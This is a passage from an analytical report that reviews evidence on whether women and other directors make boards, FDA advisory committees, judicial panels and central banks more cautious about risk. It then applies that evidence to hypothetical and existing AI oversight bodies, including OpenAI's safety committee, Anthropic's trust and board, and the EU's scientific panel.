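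When women's share of the board was one standard deviation higher, companies recalled products with life-threatening defects 16 days sooner. They also made 30% more recalls for minor defects, or about three more per company over the study period. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Female directors are quicker to recall defective medicinal products, finds study* reports that companies with women directors announced the most serious recalls 28 days (35%) sooner than companies with all-male boards, which implies that all-male boards took about 80 days. Companies with women directors also announced 120% more recalls for minor defects.

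*Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) found that one woman on a board was enough to change the number of minor recalls, but the speed of serious recalls differed only on boards with at least two women. The second result resembles the finding that a lone woman had little influence in the laboratory groups under majority rule. But at 14% women, a board of nine has one or two, so few of these boards can have had three or more, and the exact threshold is uncertain.

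More recalls for minor defects could mean that companies with more women on their boards made more faulty products, found more of the faults or hid fewer of them. Wowak and colleagues favour the last explanation, because companies have a lot of discretion over recalls for minor defects and can sometimes hide them from regulators. The quicker recalls of dangerous products support this view, since making worse products would not by itself lead a company to recall them sooner.

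However, no law or other outside event determined which companies got more women directors. After a safety scandal, a company may appoint women directors and tighten its recall procedures in the same year. Comparing each company with itself over time does not remove this problem, and adjusting for past recalls probably removes only some of it.

### Pollution and environmental lawsuits

*Are women greener?* (Liu, 2018) found that companies were sued less often over environmental violations when they had more women on their boards. The study covered 1,893 lawsuits from 2000 to 2015 against companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. The Lead South Australia's *Women on boards make corporations greener* puts the reduction at 1.5% for each additional woman. The companies faced an average of about 0.08 environmental lawsuits each per year, so a 1.5% reduction would be negligible, but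 a reduction of 1.5 percentage points would be almost a fifth.

Liu's explanation is closer to the mixture claim than to the caution claim. Liu argues in The Conversation that once women hold more than half the seats, appointing another woman makes the board less diverse and does not necessarily improve it.

Hsu and colleagues used a more direct measure, the toxic waste that American factories and other facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They compared each facility with itself over time, using 48,373 annual reports from 2002 to 2020 and adjusting for the facility's size and for trends in its industry and state. When women's share of the parent company's board was 8.6 percentage points higher, or about one seat in twelve, the facility produced 2.7% less toxic waste. A similar increase went with about 20% more practices to prevent pollution, such as changing raw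 materials or fixing leaks.

Companies with more women on their boards also spent more on overheads, by about $12 million a year for an increase of roughly one seat, though the link is significant only at the 10% level. Hsu and colleagues see this as a sign that boards with more women accept higher costs to protect the environment, but they do not attribute all the extra spending to environmental protection.

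Cleaner companies may still attract or seek out particular kinds of director. *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance*, by Chen, De Silva and Slechten, examined appointments at American companies from 2000 to 2017. It found that companies tended to choose directors whose previous companies had polluted less, especially if the candidates resembled the existing members. Facilities also released less toxic waste when their directors had better records. If women candidates tend to come from cleaner companies, their experience could explain part of what looks like an effect of sex.

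Hsu and colleagues checked some of these alternatives. Adjusting for directors' education or skills reduced the links between women directors and both environmental ratings and prevention practices by only 6% to 16%. But adjusting for skills roughly halved the link between women directors and negative environmental news, which was then no longer statistically significant. Pressure from investors could also explain the links, if the same investors push a company both to appoint women and to pollute less. In 2017, the three largest American asset managers adopted a policy requiring at least one woman on every board. The researchers adjusted for the share of each company these three owned, but that does not measure how hard they pressed the company.

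### Quotas and environmental ratings

California passed a law in 2018 requiring every listed company headquartered in the state to have at least one woman director by the end of 2019. Hsu and colleagues compared 57 Californian companies that had no women directors in 2018 with similar companies in other states. The table shows averages for 2015–17 and 2019–21. The environmental score comes from the data company Refinitiv and averaged 0.21 across the full sample.

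| | California, before | California, after | Other states, before | Other states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of board | 2.2% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Environmental score | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The Californian companies' scores rose by 0.021 more than the others', or by 0.030 after adjustment. Comparing 43 of these companies with Californian companies that already had at least two women directors gave a similar result, so a change that affected all Californian companies equally cannot explain the difference.

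Yet the scores started near zero and stayed far below average. Refinitiv assesses companies' commitments as well as their results, so these companies may only have begun to publish environmental policies. Hardly any of them had recorded prevention practices or negative environmental news, so Hsu and colleagues could not test whether the quota reduced actual pollution. The estimate is also suspiciously large. For each percentage point of women added, the score rose about five times as much as in the researchers' main comparison of the same companies over time. The first woman on a board may matter more than later ones, but the gap could also reflect other changes at these companies. *What Do Women Bring to the Boardroom?*, the researchers' 2025 summary, calls the evidence for a causal link "compelling", which is too strong for a test on 57 companies in one state.

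Evidence from other quotas is similar. Hsu and colleagues cite Ginglinger and Raskopf, who studied France's 2011 quota and found that women directors improved companies' environmental and social performance, mainly through their oversight and expertise. Rennes School of Business describes a study in which companies with at least two women directors emitted less greenhouse gas, but having only one made no significant difference. The link was stronger after countries introduced quotas, and it came mainly from women who were independent directors rather than executives.

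*Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026) collected 533 estimates of how a company's rating for environmental, social and governance performance changes when the share of women on its board rises by one percentage point. The estimates ranged from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 5.9. At those extremes, having one more woman on a nine-member board would lower the rating by about 31 points or raise it by about 66, neither of which is believable. The analysis also suggests that the average published estimate may overstate any real effect.

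### Workplace injuries

Wowak, Yoonseock Son and Corinne Post studied 266 American companies from 2002 to 2011 and found fewer workplace accidents and injuries where boards had more women. Roddel (2025), in *Corporate boards with more women in positions of power lead to safer workplaces*, reports that the link was considerably stronger when women held powerful positions on important board committees. This result is useful for designing safety committees because it suggests that the number of women on a board may not show how much influence they have.

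Independent directors, who do not work for the company, are a serious rival explanation. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring listed companies to have a majority of them. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (Guo and Wang, 2024) compared workplaces of companies that had to change their boards with those of companies that did not. At the companies that had to change, injury and illness rates fell by 9% of their average, and the probability of violating federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. These companies also spent more on safety and more often tied their chief executives' pay to it.

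This change took effect near the start of the period that Wowak, Son and Post studied. If companies filled some of their new independent seats with women, injuries could have fallen because the new directors were independent rather than because they were women. Guo and Wang also found the improvement mainly in companies with above-average ownership by long-term, employee-friendly institutional investors.

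Managers are another possible cause. In *Do Women Executives Make Workplaces Safer?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues found fewer safety violations at companies with more women in top management, particularly where the board also had more women. A company that promotes women at every level may be safer because of its managers, its directors or a culture that predates both.

### Data breaches and better reporting

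Data breaches are the closest of these harms to a diffuse AI risk, since one breach can expose millions of people to a small loss each. *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* (Lending, Minnick and Schorno, 2018) analysed 271 American breaches from 2004 to 2012. Companies with smaller boards and more financial expertise were less likely to suffer a breach. Companies also improved their governance after a breach, so a study that measured governance only afterwards could wrongly suggest that good governance makes breaches more likely. These results do not cover boards' demographic makeup.

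Research on women and cybersecurity has looked at what companies disclose. Elnahass, Ahmed and Trinh (2025), in *Empowering Women to Lead Cybersecurity*, found that large American companies with women executives on their boards were more likely to disclose information about it. Disclosure helps customers protect themselves, but it does not show that a company's systems are safer. The same problem affects some of the other results:

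| Result where boards have more women | Kind of action | Could better reporting alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster recalls of dangerous products | Reaction | No |
| More recalls for minor defects | Reaction | Yes |
| Less toxic waste | Prevention | No |
| More pollution-prevention practices | Prevention | Yes |
| Fewer workplace injuries | Prevention | No |
| Higher environmental ratings | Mixed | Yes |

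More honest companies would record more waste and injuries, so better reporting would hide an improvement in these figures, not create one. It would also make recalls look slower, because the researchers counted from when a company first learned of a defect, and a careful company would record an earlier date.

### Racial and ethnic diversity

Only two of these studies report results on race or ethnicity, and the results conflict. Wowak, Son and Post found the same link with workplace safety for non-white directors as for women, and each link was stronger on boards with more members of the other group. Hsu and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in a board's ethnic diversity was associated with about 10% more negative environmental news about the company. They found no significant link between ethnic diversity and environmental ratings or prevention practices.

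News coverage partly reflects how closely journalists watch a company, so the second result may not mean that these companies did more damage. The researchers had data on directors' ethnicity for only about a third of their sample. Neither result comes from studying a quota or any other outside change in boards' racial makeup, and neither shows whether Black, Hispanic and Asian directors differ from one another. Both results are too weak a basis for predicting even the direction of an effect.

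### Compared with the evidence on financial risk

There is better reason to expect women directors to reduce harm to outsiders than to reduce financial risk. The link between women directors and volatility disappeared when Sila and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, but the links with recalls and toxic waste remained under the same kind of comparison. Recalls and toxic waste are also closer to technological risk than volatility is, and the findings on them mostly point in the same direction.

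The evidence that women cause the reduction is weaker, however. Researchers have tested the financial results with several quotas and with methods that account for the influence of past risk on appointments. For harm to outsiders, the Californian test covers only a rating, and the best test of workplace safety concerns independent directors rather than women. Directors' deaths could provide another test, because they change a board for reasons unrelated to its safety record. Hsu and colleagues cite research by Schmid and Urban that used the deaths of women directors, but it measured share prices. A small effect on routine harms is more likely than none, and the 2.7% reduction in toxic waste is a more believable guide to its size than the larger figures for recalls.

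Companies reduce waste and injuries by preventing harm, but these hazards are familiar, and managers can measure and reduce them year by year. The recall study examines what companies did after a dangerous product was on sale. A board that recalls a faulty stent quickly may have been as willing as any other to approve it, and a fast recall would be little help with an AI model that others had already copied. None of these studies observed boards deciding whether to introduce a new technology whose dangers were unknown.

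## Regulatory committees, courts and central banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether a new drug or medical device is safe and effective. These experts judge products that few people have used outside clinical trials. Like a board considering an AI model, they can mistakenly approve a dangerous product or reject a useful one. They vote in public and the FDA publishes transcripts, so researchers can compare men and women who heard the same evidence and answered the same question.

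In courts and some university hiring committees, officials assign members at random or nearly so. Researchers can therefore study how one member affects the others without worrying that someone picked that member to suit the case.

### Who sits on an FDA committee

An FDA advisory committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, according to the agency. Members serve for up to four years, and most are physicians, scientists or statisticians. The FDA also invites temporary members who know about the product under review. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that they made up half of the participants at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021. Many committees also include representatives of consumers, patients or industry. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives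 where the law allows, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

Federal law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of points of view but gives little guidance on how to achieve one. In the early 1990s, the department that oversees the FDA aimed for a roster with 20% women and 10% minority members, or about two women and one minority member on a committee of nine. *Committee Membership*, a chapter of a 1992 Institute of Medicine report, describes the target and notes that some people at the FDA and on its committees found it onerous and thought it could keep out candidates with more expertise.

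The Institute's panel recommended that the FDA keep seeking women and minority experts but waive the policy in fields that had too few of them. It defended diversity as a way to get a range of viewpoints on questions that are "seldom purely technical", not as a way to make committees more cautious.

The FDA's advisory committees don't make the final decision. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases (88%) from 2010 to 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. If a committee became more cautious, the agency might overrule it more often. The FDA has also been consulting its committees less. It held only seven meetings in 2025 and went against the committee's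 advice after three of them, according to McKenzie's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026).

### How men and women vote on new products

Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, analysed 521 votes from 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. Women made up 22% of the voting members. Their odds of voting against a device, rather than for it, were 0.93 times men's, close to no difference, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.53. If 25% of men opposed a device, that interval would be consistent with 16% to 34% of women opposing it.

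Profession made a clearer difference. Compared with physicians, members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians, such as engineers, pharmacists and ethicists, had 2.4 times the odds of opposing a device. The odds also rose by about 10% with each meeting a member had attended. Neither men nor physicians opposed devices more often, although the researchers had expected both groups to.

Members' opinions of the particular device mattered most. Of the members who thought a device was safe or effective but not both, 56% voted against it, compared with 12% of all other members.

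*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) uses a much larger dataset of 10,390 votes on 803 questions between 2007 and 2020. About a third of the 1,647 members were women. The data include votes on medical devices, so the two studies probably share some votes.

Canen and Iaryczower's model gives a precise meaning to a member's risk tolerance. Suppose a member thinks that rejecting a bad product is r times as valuable as approving a good one, and that the chance of the product being safe and effective is q. Approval then has an expected value of q, and rejection has an expected value of r × (1 − q). The member votes yes if

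q ≥ r / (1 + r)

A member who values approving a good product and stopping a bad one equally (r = 1) will vote yes if the product is at least 50% likely to be safe and effective. A member who values stopping a bad product three times as much as approving a good one (r = 3) needs to be at least 75% sure. A higher r means a lower tolerance for risk.

Canen and Iaryczower compared people who voted on the same question to see which members were harder to convince. This matters because approval rates range from 41% of questions before the committee on reproductive and urologic drugs to 96% before the one on blood products. If more women sat on the first committee, a simple count of votes would make women look cautious even if they voted exactly as their male colleagues did. The table gives the estimated differences between members answering the same question, adjusted for their other recorded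 characteristics.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|
| Government scientists, compared with members outside government and research institutions | −5.8 points |
| Women, compared with men, on whether benefits outweigh risks | −2.8 points |
| Women, compared with men, on safety | +1.0 point |
| Women, compared with men, on effectiveness | +2.0 points |
| Members with a medical degree, compared with those without | +2.1 points |

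Women voted much like men on safety and effectiveness, but they were more reluctant to say that a product's benefits outweighed its risks. About a fifth of the questions compared benefits with risks. In the approval rule, safety corresponds to the expected loss, p × L, and effectiveness to the benefit, B. The margin for caution, m, matters only when the two are weighed against each other. The women on these committees may therefore have seen the same dangers and benefits as the men but wanted a larger margin. Similarly, among the computing students described earlier, men and women rated the risks of AI systems alike, but the women were less willing to adopt them.

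This is the best evidence of a sex difference on a body that rules on new technology, but it is not strong. Canen and Iaryczower checked three kinds of question for a sex gap particular to that kind, and found one. A single test would produce a result this strong by chance about 1.6% of the time, but at least one of three tests would do so about 5% of the time. Their model also assumes that sex affects how much members value avoiding each kind of mistake, not what they believe about the product beforehand, and votes alone cannot confirm this assumption.

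Even if the difference is real, it would rarely change a committee's advice. In the earlier example, a board of nine men who each had a 60% chance of voting yes approved 73% of models. Replacing four of the men with women whose chance is 2.8 points lower would reduce that to about 71%. Together, all the personal characteristics in the analysis explained less than 1% of the variation in how members voted on the same question.

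Government scientists were about 5.8 points less likely to vote yes when the question concerned a company's product, but the gap almost vanished on proposals from the FDA itself. Perhaps these scientists distrust companies more than they dislike risk, or perhaps they trust the agency's staff. Someone who has been cautious about one organisation's proposals may not be as cautious about another's, so appointing government scientists may not make a committee more cautious on every question.

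Canen and Iaryczower also simulated committees made up of government scientists or of researchers from top institutions. Neither change improved every committee's advice. Some committees already reject too many good products, and more cautious members would make that worse.

Neither study recorded members' race or ethnicity, so their results say nothing about the old target for minority members.

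### Financial ties and members' roles

The 2.8-point gap can be compared with differences in FDA votes associated with financial ties. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest in the company seeking approval, but not in its competitors, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who served on advisory boards only for that company. Members with interests in both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from those without ties.

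If 63% of members without ties vote for a drug, these ratios imply that 72% of members with an interest only in its maker will vote for it (9 points more), as will 89% of those who advise only its maker (26 points more). The estimate for advisers is imprecise, since its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 15 for the ratio, or 73% to 96% voting yes. But the estimates for exclusive financial ties are several times the largest estimate for sex.

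The ties may not have caused the votes. Companies often hire advisers who already believe in their approach, and these advisers might vote for the companies' drugs without being paid. Other researchers also dispute the size of the effect. Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) examined 5,719 votes and found that 64.2% of experts with financial ties voted for approval, compared with 62.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing everyone with ties would have changed five recommendations on 416 drugs. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, although the institute had outside referees review the work.

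Cooper and Golec (2019), two members of the same team, later found in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* that whether members with ties favor approval depends on the definition of a tie. These members were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure, but less likely under a broader one. Most of the ties in the institute's sample involved a competitor of the company under review, so counting all ties together could hide the bias that Pham-Kanter found among members tied only to that company.

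Patient and consumer representatives both speak for the public, but the institute's figures show that, among those without financial ties, 68% of patient representatives voted for approval, compared with 56% of consumer representatives. A patient whose disease has no good treatment has more to gain from a new drug, and so may assign a higher value to B. A consumer advocate may think first of people who would take the drug unnecessarily. The 12-point gap suggests that an organisation's choice of whom a member represents can matter more than the member's sex.

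Changing a committee's membership for one purpose can have side effects. Cooper and Golec studied a law that effectively kept experts with financial conflicts off the committees. Members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, although critics of the drug industry might have expected them to fall. A rule on sex or race could likewise change a committee's expertise, experience or ties to industry, and these changes could affect its votes more than the intended change.

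### Copying, discussion and dissent

If members copy their colleagues, the voting record will hide real differences between men and women. Until August 2007, FDA committee members announced their votes one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own judgment if the earlier votes went the other way. Economists call this herding, and it occurred in about 9% of votes. Temporary members were more prone to it than standing members.

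The FDA then switched to simultaneous electronic voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compared 563 meetings before and after the change. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%. Its explanation is that members could no longer wait for their colleagues' votes, so they had to find out during the discussion what the others knew. They asked one another more questions, shared the talking more equally and covered a wider range of topics. These changes in discussion accounted for most of the fall in unanimous votes.

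Under the new voting procedure, committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs, and the drugs they recommended were less likely to have serious safety problems later. The procedure may therefore have made committees more accurate without making them more cautious. But Congress also restricted financial conflicts of interest on committees in 2007, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two reforms.

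The studies of men's and women's votes used simultaneous votes, so members could not follow colleagues who had already voted. Colleagues could still influence them in discussion, however, and on the device panels women spoke 187 fewer words per meeting than men in the same profession, a difference equal to about 15% of the average member's total. The gap was larger between lone women and men in the laboratory groups that decided by majority, but the device panels usually had two or three women.

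How the committees end their discussions may help explain this. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that 14 of 15 committees kept talking until every member was ready to stop, even though they decided by majority vote. This makes it hard to silence a dissenter. Similarly, in the laboratory, a lone woman spoke nearly as much as the men when the group needed her agreement. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues suggest going further by giving each member a fixed amount of speaking time.

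Members who voice concerns about a product may still vote to approve it. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, reviewed transcripts from 1998 to 2005 for an advocacy group and found that many members strongly criticised a product and then voted for approval. Some described pressure to conform. A board that recruits members who see more danger and gives them plenty of time to talk could therefore still approve the same products.

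Where committee members sit may also affect how they vote. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, found that members of a heart-device panel whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the voting minority. This held even when members voted simultaneously, though the evidence was weaker. A researcher comparing men's and women's votes would need to know whether they tended to sit in different places.

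### Judges assigned almost at random

Panels of three judges hear most appeals in the US federal courts. Courts generally assign the judges by lottery or rotation, without regard to the subject of the case, so a judge with strong views on pollution cannot choose to hear pollution cases. Over many cases, panels with a woman and panels without one should therefore face equally strong claims on average. However, the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Marin Levy found that panels in some courts had a different political mix from the one random assignment would produce.

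Randomly assigning cases makes the cases comparable, but the judges may still differ in ways other than sex. Democratic presidents have appointed a larger share of women than Republican presidents have, so if women judges vote more often for environmental rules, the reason may be their politics rather than their sex.

In a 2010 study, Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin tried to separate the effect of a judge's sex from that of the judge's politics. They compared male and female judges matched on politics and other recorded traits. Across 13 areas of law, they found a consistent effect of sex only in sex-discrimination cases, where male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely than similar female judges to side with the person alleging discrimination. Men were also significantly more likely to side with that person when a woman sat on their panel, which is known as a panel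 effect.

They found no consistent effect in 12 of the 13 areas, including environmental cases, the area closest to technological risk. However, judges in these cases usually decide whether a regulator acted lawfully, not whether a hazard is acceptable. A judge could think a chemical very dangerous and still rule that the regulator had no authority to ban it.

Boyd, Epstein and Martin think their results best fit an explanation based on information. Women judges are more likely to have faced sex discrimination at work, so their male colleagues treat them as well informed about it. Women have no such experience of most environmental disputes. If this is right, a new member's influence will vary from one risk to another, depending on whether colleagues think the member knows something relevant.

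Politics has a much clearer effect in environmental cases. The legal scholar Richard Revesz studied the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to environmental rules. Judges' votes varied with the party of the president who had appointed them, and even more with the party of the presidents who had appointed the other two judges on the panel.

Cass Sunstein and colleagues later found a similar pattern in companies' challenges to environmental rules. Judges appointed by Democrats voted to uphold the rules more often than judges appointed by Republicans, by more than 10 percentage points. In many areas of law, judges voted more in line with their party when both colleagues shared it, and less so when neither did. This resembles the group polarization described earlier. Both a judge's own party and the colleagues' party therefore mattered in the same broad area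 where Boyd and colleagues found no consistent effect of sex.

Race can also have a large effect, at least in cases about race. The political scientist Jonathan Kastellec studied appeals over affirmative action programmes, which favour disadvantaged groups in matters such as hiring. Black judges were significantly more likely than other judges to support these programmes. Adding one Black judge to a three-judge panel that would otherwise have had none made the panel almost certain to uphold the programme. Since that judge has only one vote, at least one colleague must have voted differently than they would have on a panel without a Black judge.

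Kastellec's result is good evidence that a single minority member can change a group's decision. It does not show that minority members are more cautious, because the cases concerned affirmative action rather than risk. Colleagues may also see a Black judge as especially well informed about affirmative action, so a panel reviewing the safety of a reactor might respond quite differently to a minority member.

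### Hiring committees drawn by lot

Italy and Spain have used lotteries to choose the professors who decide which candidates qualify for academic promotion. In 2017, Manuel Bagues, Mauro Sylos-Labini and Natalia Zinovyeva published a study of about 100,000 applications and 8,000 evaluators in these systems. The lotteries gave some committees more women than others by chance, which is close to the random assignment that would be ideal for studying company boards.

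Committees with more women did not approve more or better women candidates. Women evaluators were not significantly more favourable to women candidates than men were, but men became less favourable to these candidates once a woman joined the committee. The men may have felt less need to guard against bias with a woman there to do it, or they may have reacted against her presence, but the voting records do not show which.

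In the discrimination cases, by contrast, a woman's presence made male judges more favourable to the person alleging discrimination. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that a new member can change how existing members vote, and they show that the change can go in either direction. If a company appoints a woman to a safety committee because it expects her to be cautious, the men could become more cautious too, or they could rely on her to worry about the risks.

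### Central banks and interest rates

A central bank's rate-setting committee risks rapid price rises if it sets interest rates too low and job cuts if it sets them too high. Economists call members who prefer higher rates hawks and those who prefer lower rates doves.

Donato Masciandaro, Paola Profeta and Davide Romelli compared central banks in many countries and found that boards with a larger share of women set higher interest rates at the same level of inflation. This finding and the votes of individual members of Sweden's central bank both suggest that women on these boards are, on average, more hawkish than men.

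Higher rates reduce the danger of inflation but increase the danger of unemployment. A cautious member who feared a recession above all would therefore vote for lower rates. The result shows which danger a board takes more seriously, but not whether it dislikes risk in general.

Governments also do not appoint central bankers at random. Suppose a government wants to convince investors that it is serious about inflation, so it replaces several long-serving men with stricter economists, some of them women. The share of women and interest rates would both rise, but the government's change of policy would have caused both. Women may also have to seem tougher on inflation than men to win the job, in which case the difference between male and female central bankers would come from selection.

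Comparing individual votes in Sweden avoids part of this problem, because members who vote at the same meeting face the same economy, but it does not remove selection effects. Few women have served on the Swedish board, so the strong views of one or two members can look like a difference between the sexes.

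## AI oversight boards weighing catastrophic and diffuse risks

The fourth premise is that findings about the risks in earlier studies carry over to AI, which is more plausible for some AI risks than for others. Almost everything those studies measured, from share prices to toxic waste, gives decision-makers feedback that can reveal a mistake. A central bank that sets interest rates too low can see prices rise over the following year and change course, and a committee that wrongly backs a drug may learn of the danger once a few thousand patients have taken it.

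### Two proposals

Suppose a board of nine has two items on its agenda. One is the release of a research model that could speed up the discovery of medicines and save an expected 3,000 lives. The staff estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster that kills a million people, so the expected loss is 1,000 deaths. The other is a model that decides loan applications. Each year 500,000 people will apply, 50,000 of them from one ethnic minority, and the model will wrongly refuse 2% of the minority applicants, or 1,000 people.

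The research model will most likely kill nobody, while the lending model will almost certainly harm about 1,000 people every year. Loan officers could easily check for the lending error by re-examining the first month's refusals, which would include about 80 wrongly refused people from the minority, but nobody can check a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster that way.

Suppose one member, Abel, thinks the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and another, Brandt, thinks it is 1 in 200. Abel expects 100 deaths on average and votes yes. Brandt expects 5,000, more than the medicines would save, and votes no. If companies then released 100 similar models without a disaster, neither member would have to change their mind, even though their estimates differ fiftyfold. The chance of 100 releases without a disaster is 99% if Abel is right and 61% if Brandt is right.

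Board members see little evidence that could correct their initial beliefs about a catastrophe, so those beliefs can last for years. If men and women bring different beliefs to the board, those differences will last too.

### Untested odds and the burden of proof

A gap between men's and women's risk estimates as large as those found in surveys of other hazards would affect approval here. Suppose the typical man on a board accepts the staff's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and one standard deviation of opinion is a factor of ten. If women's estimates were 0.3 standard deviations higher, as in the German and Greek survey of mobile-phone radiation, the typical woman would put the chance at 1 in 500. Members who want no extra margin approve the research model if they put the chance below 3 in 1,000, so about 68% of the men and 57% of the women would approve it.

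But nobody has found such a gap among directors. In YouGov's poll of the public, men and women were equally likely to name AI as a cause of human extinction. In the nanotechnology experiment, people with opposing worldviews drew opposite conclusions from the same balanced account, which suggests that worldview may matter more than sex when a technology is unfamiliar.

Members must also decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. After 100 releases without a disaster, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster per release is below about 3%, 30 times the staff's estimate. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe releases. Even if two boards held the same beliefs about the risk, one that releases models unless someone proves them too dangerous would approve the research model, while one that withholds models until someone proves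 them safe enough would refuse it.

A company can set the burden of proof in advance in the board's mandate. If it doesn't, each member has to choose one, and a demographic difference in ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, could affect the result. In a 2009 study, Lex Borghans, James Heckman and colleagues offered Dutch secondary-school pupils gambles with known and unknown odds. The girls were more risk-averse than the boys when they knew the odds. When the researchers made the odds slightly uncertain, however, the boys wanted extra compensation and the girls did not, and both reacted similarly to further uncertainty. Teenagers are poor stand-ins for directors, but the result suggests that lottery choices may not predict how women will vote on catastrophic AI risks.

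The FDA votes are a closer comparison because women were slightly more reluctant to say that benefits outweighed risks, which may mean that they put a heavier burden of proof on the manufacturer. But the committees had clinical trial results to review. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the evidence supports at most a guess that more women would make a board slightly more cautious.

### Noticing a harm, and whose harm it is

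The lending model raises a different problem, because the board may never realise there is anything to discuss. If the model makes no mistakes with other applicants, it wrongly refuses 1,000 people out of 500,000, or 0.2%. A board that sees only this overall figure will probably be pleased, so someone has to ask for the figures by ethnic group.

Suppose each of the nine members has a 5% chance of asking. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. If the company replaces one member with somebody who has a 20% chance of asking, perhaps because a bank once unfairly refused their parents a loan, the figure rises to 47%. Replacing three members this way raises it to 62%. One new member can matter even on a board that decides by majority, since asking a question requires no votes. But the member has to speak up, and lone women did so less than men in the laboratory groups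 that decided by majority.

Once the board knows about the error, it must decide how much weight to give the harm. If the refused applicants lose $3 million a year in total and correcting the model would cost $2 million, a member who counts their losses in full will vote to correct it, but one who counts those losses at half their value will not.

Research on courts is the most relevant to this second step. Women judges affected how their male colleagues voted in sex-discrimination cases, and Black judges affected how their colleagues voted on affirmative action. A dispute over a lending model that wrongs a minority is much more like those cases than like a dispute over a reactor. The studies of recalls and toxic waste also suggest that boards with more women may give somewhat more weight to harm to outsiders.

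None of this research directly tests whether diverse boards are better at noticing harms. People bring discrimination cases after they have already noticed the harm, and factories have to report their toxic waste whether or not a director asks about it. The nearest evidence is Pew's finding that women who work on AI are more likely than their male colleagues to think designers overlook Black adults' views. That opinion about the industry doesn't show that these women would catch an error in a particular model.

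The fourth premise is therefore more credible for diffuse risks than for catastrophic ones, and most credible where a harm falls on an identifiable group and the new member knows something about that group's experience. But a wealthy director may share an ethnicity with the refused applicants and know no more than anyone else about applying for a loan on a low income.

### The bodies that exist at the end of 2026

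Few of the bodies that now oversee advanced AI can stop a release, but OpenAI's safety committee can. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, its members were Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, three men and one woman.

Anthropic's main safeguard, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, influences the company's decisions indirectly. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees generally have the authority to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. When Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust, it said that the trustees hold no shares in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the other three as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global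 health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Stubbs. All four are men, and a fifth seat was vacant in October 2026. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so their outlook is likely to influence who joins next.

A trustee's caution can affect a release only through the directors the Trust elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held the seven board seats in October 2026. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had yet to fill a fourth seat. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

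That made four men and two women. Both women held seats that the Trust does not fill, one as a senior executive and the other as the investors' choice. Judging this board's caution by its number of women would therefore mean relying on directors who had some of the strongest reasons to want the company to grow.

The vacancy mattered more than the balance of men and women. With six directors, the board could split three to three, and loops reports that the chief executive would then normally break the tie. A seventh director of either sex would end that power by preventing ties whenever everyone voted. Under the structure in Anthropic's filing, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance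 body, not an AI safety body".

Governments have set up larger groups with less power. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who advise officials and alert them to systemic risks from general-purpose models. Its members took office in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In October, the Commission reports, they held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models and about AI that improves itself. The panel can warn the Commission's AI Office, but the office decides whether to act.

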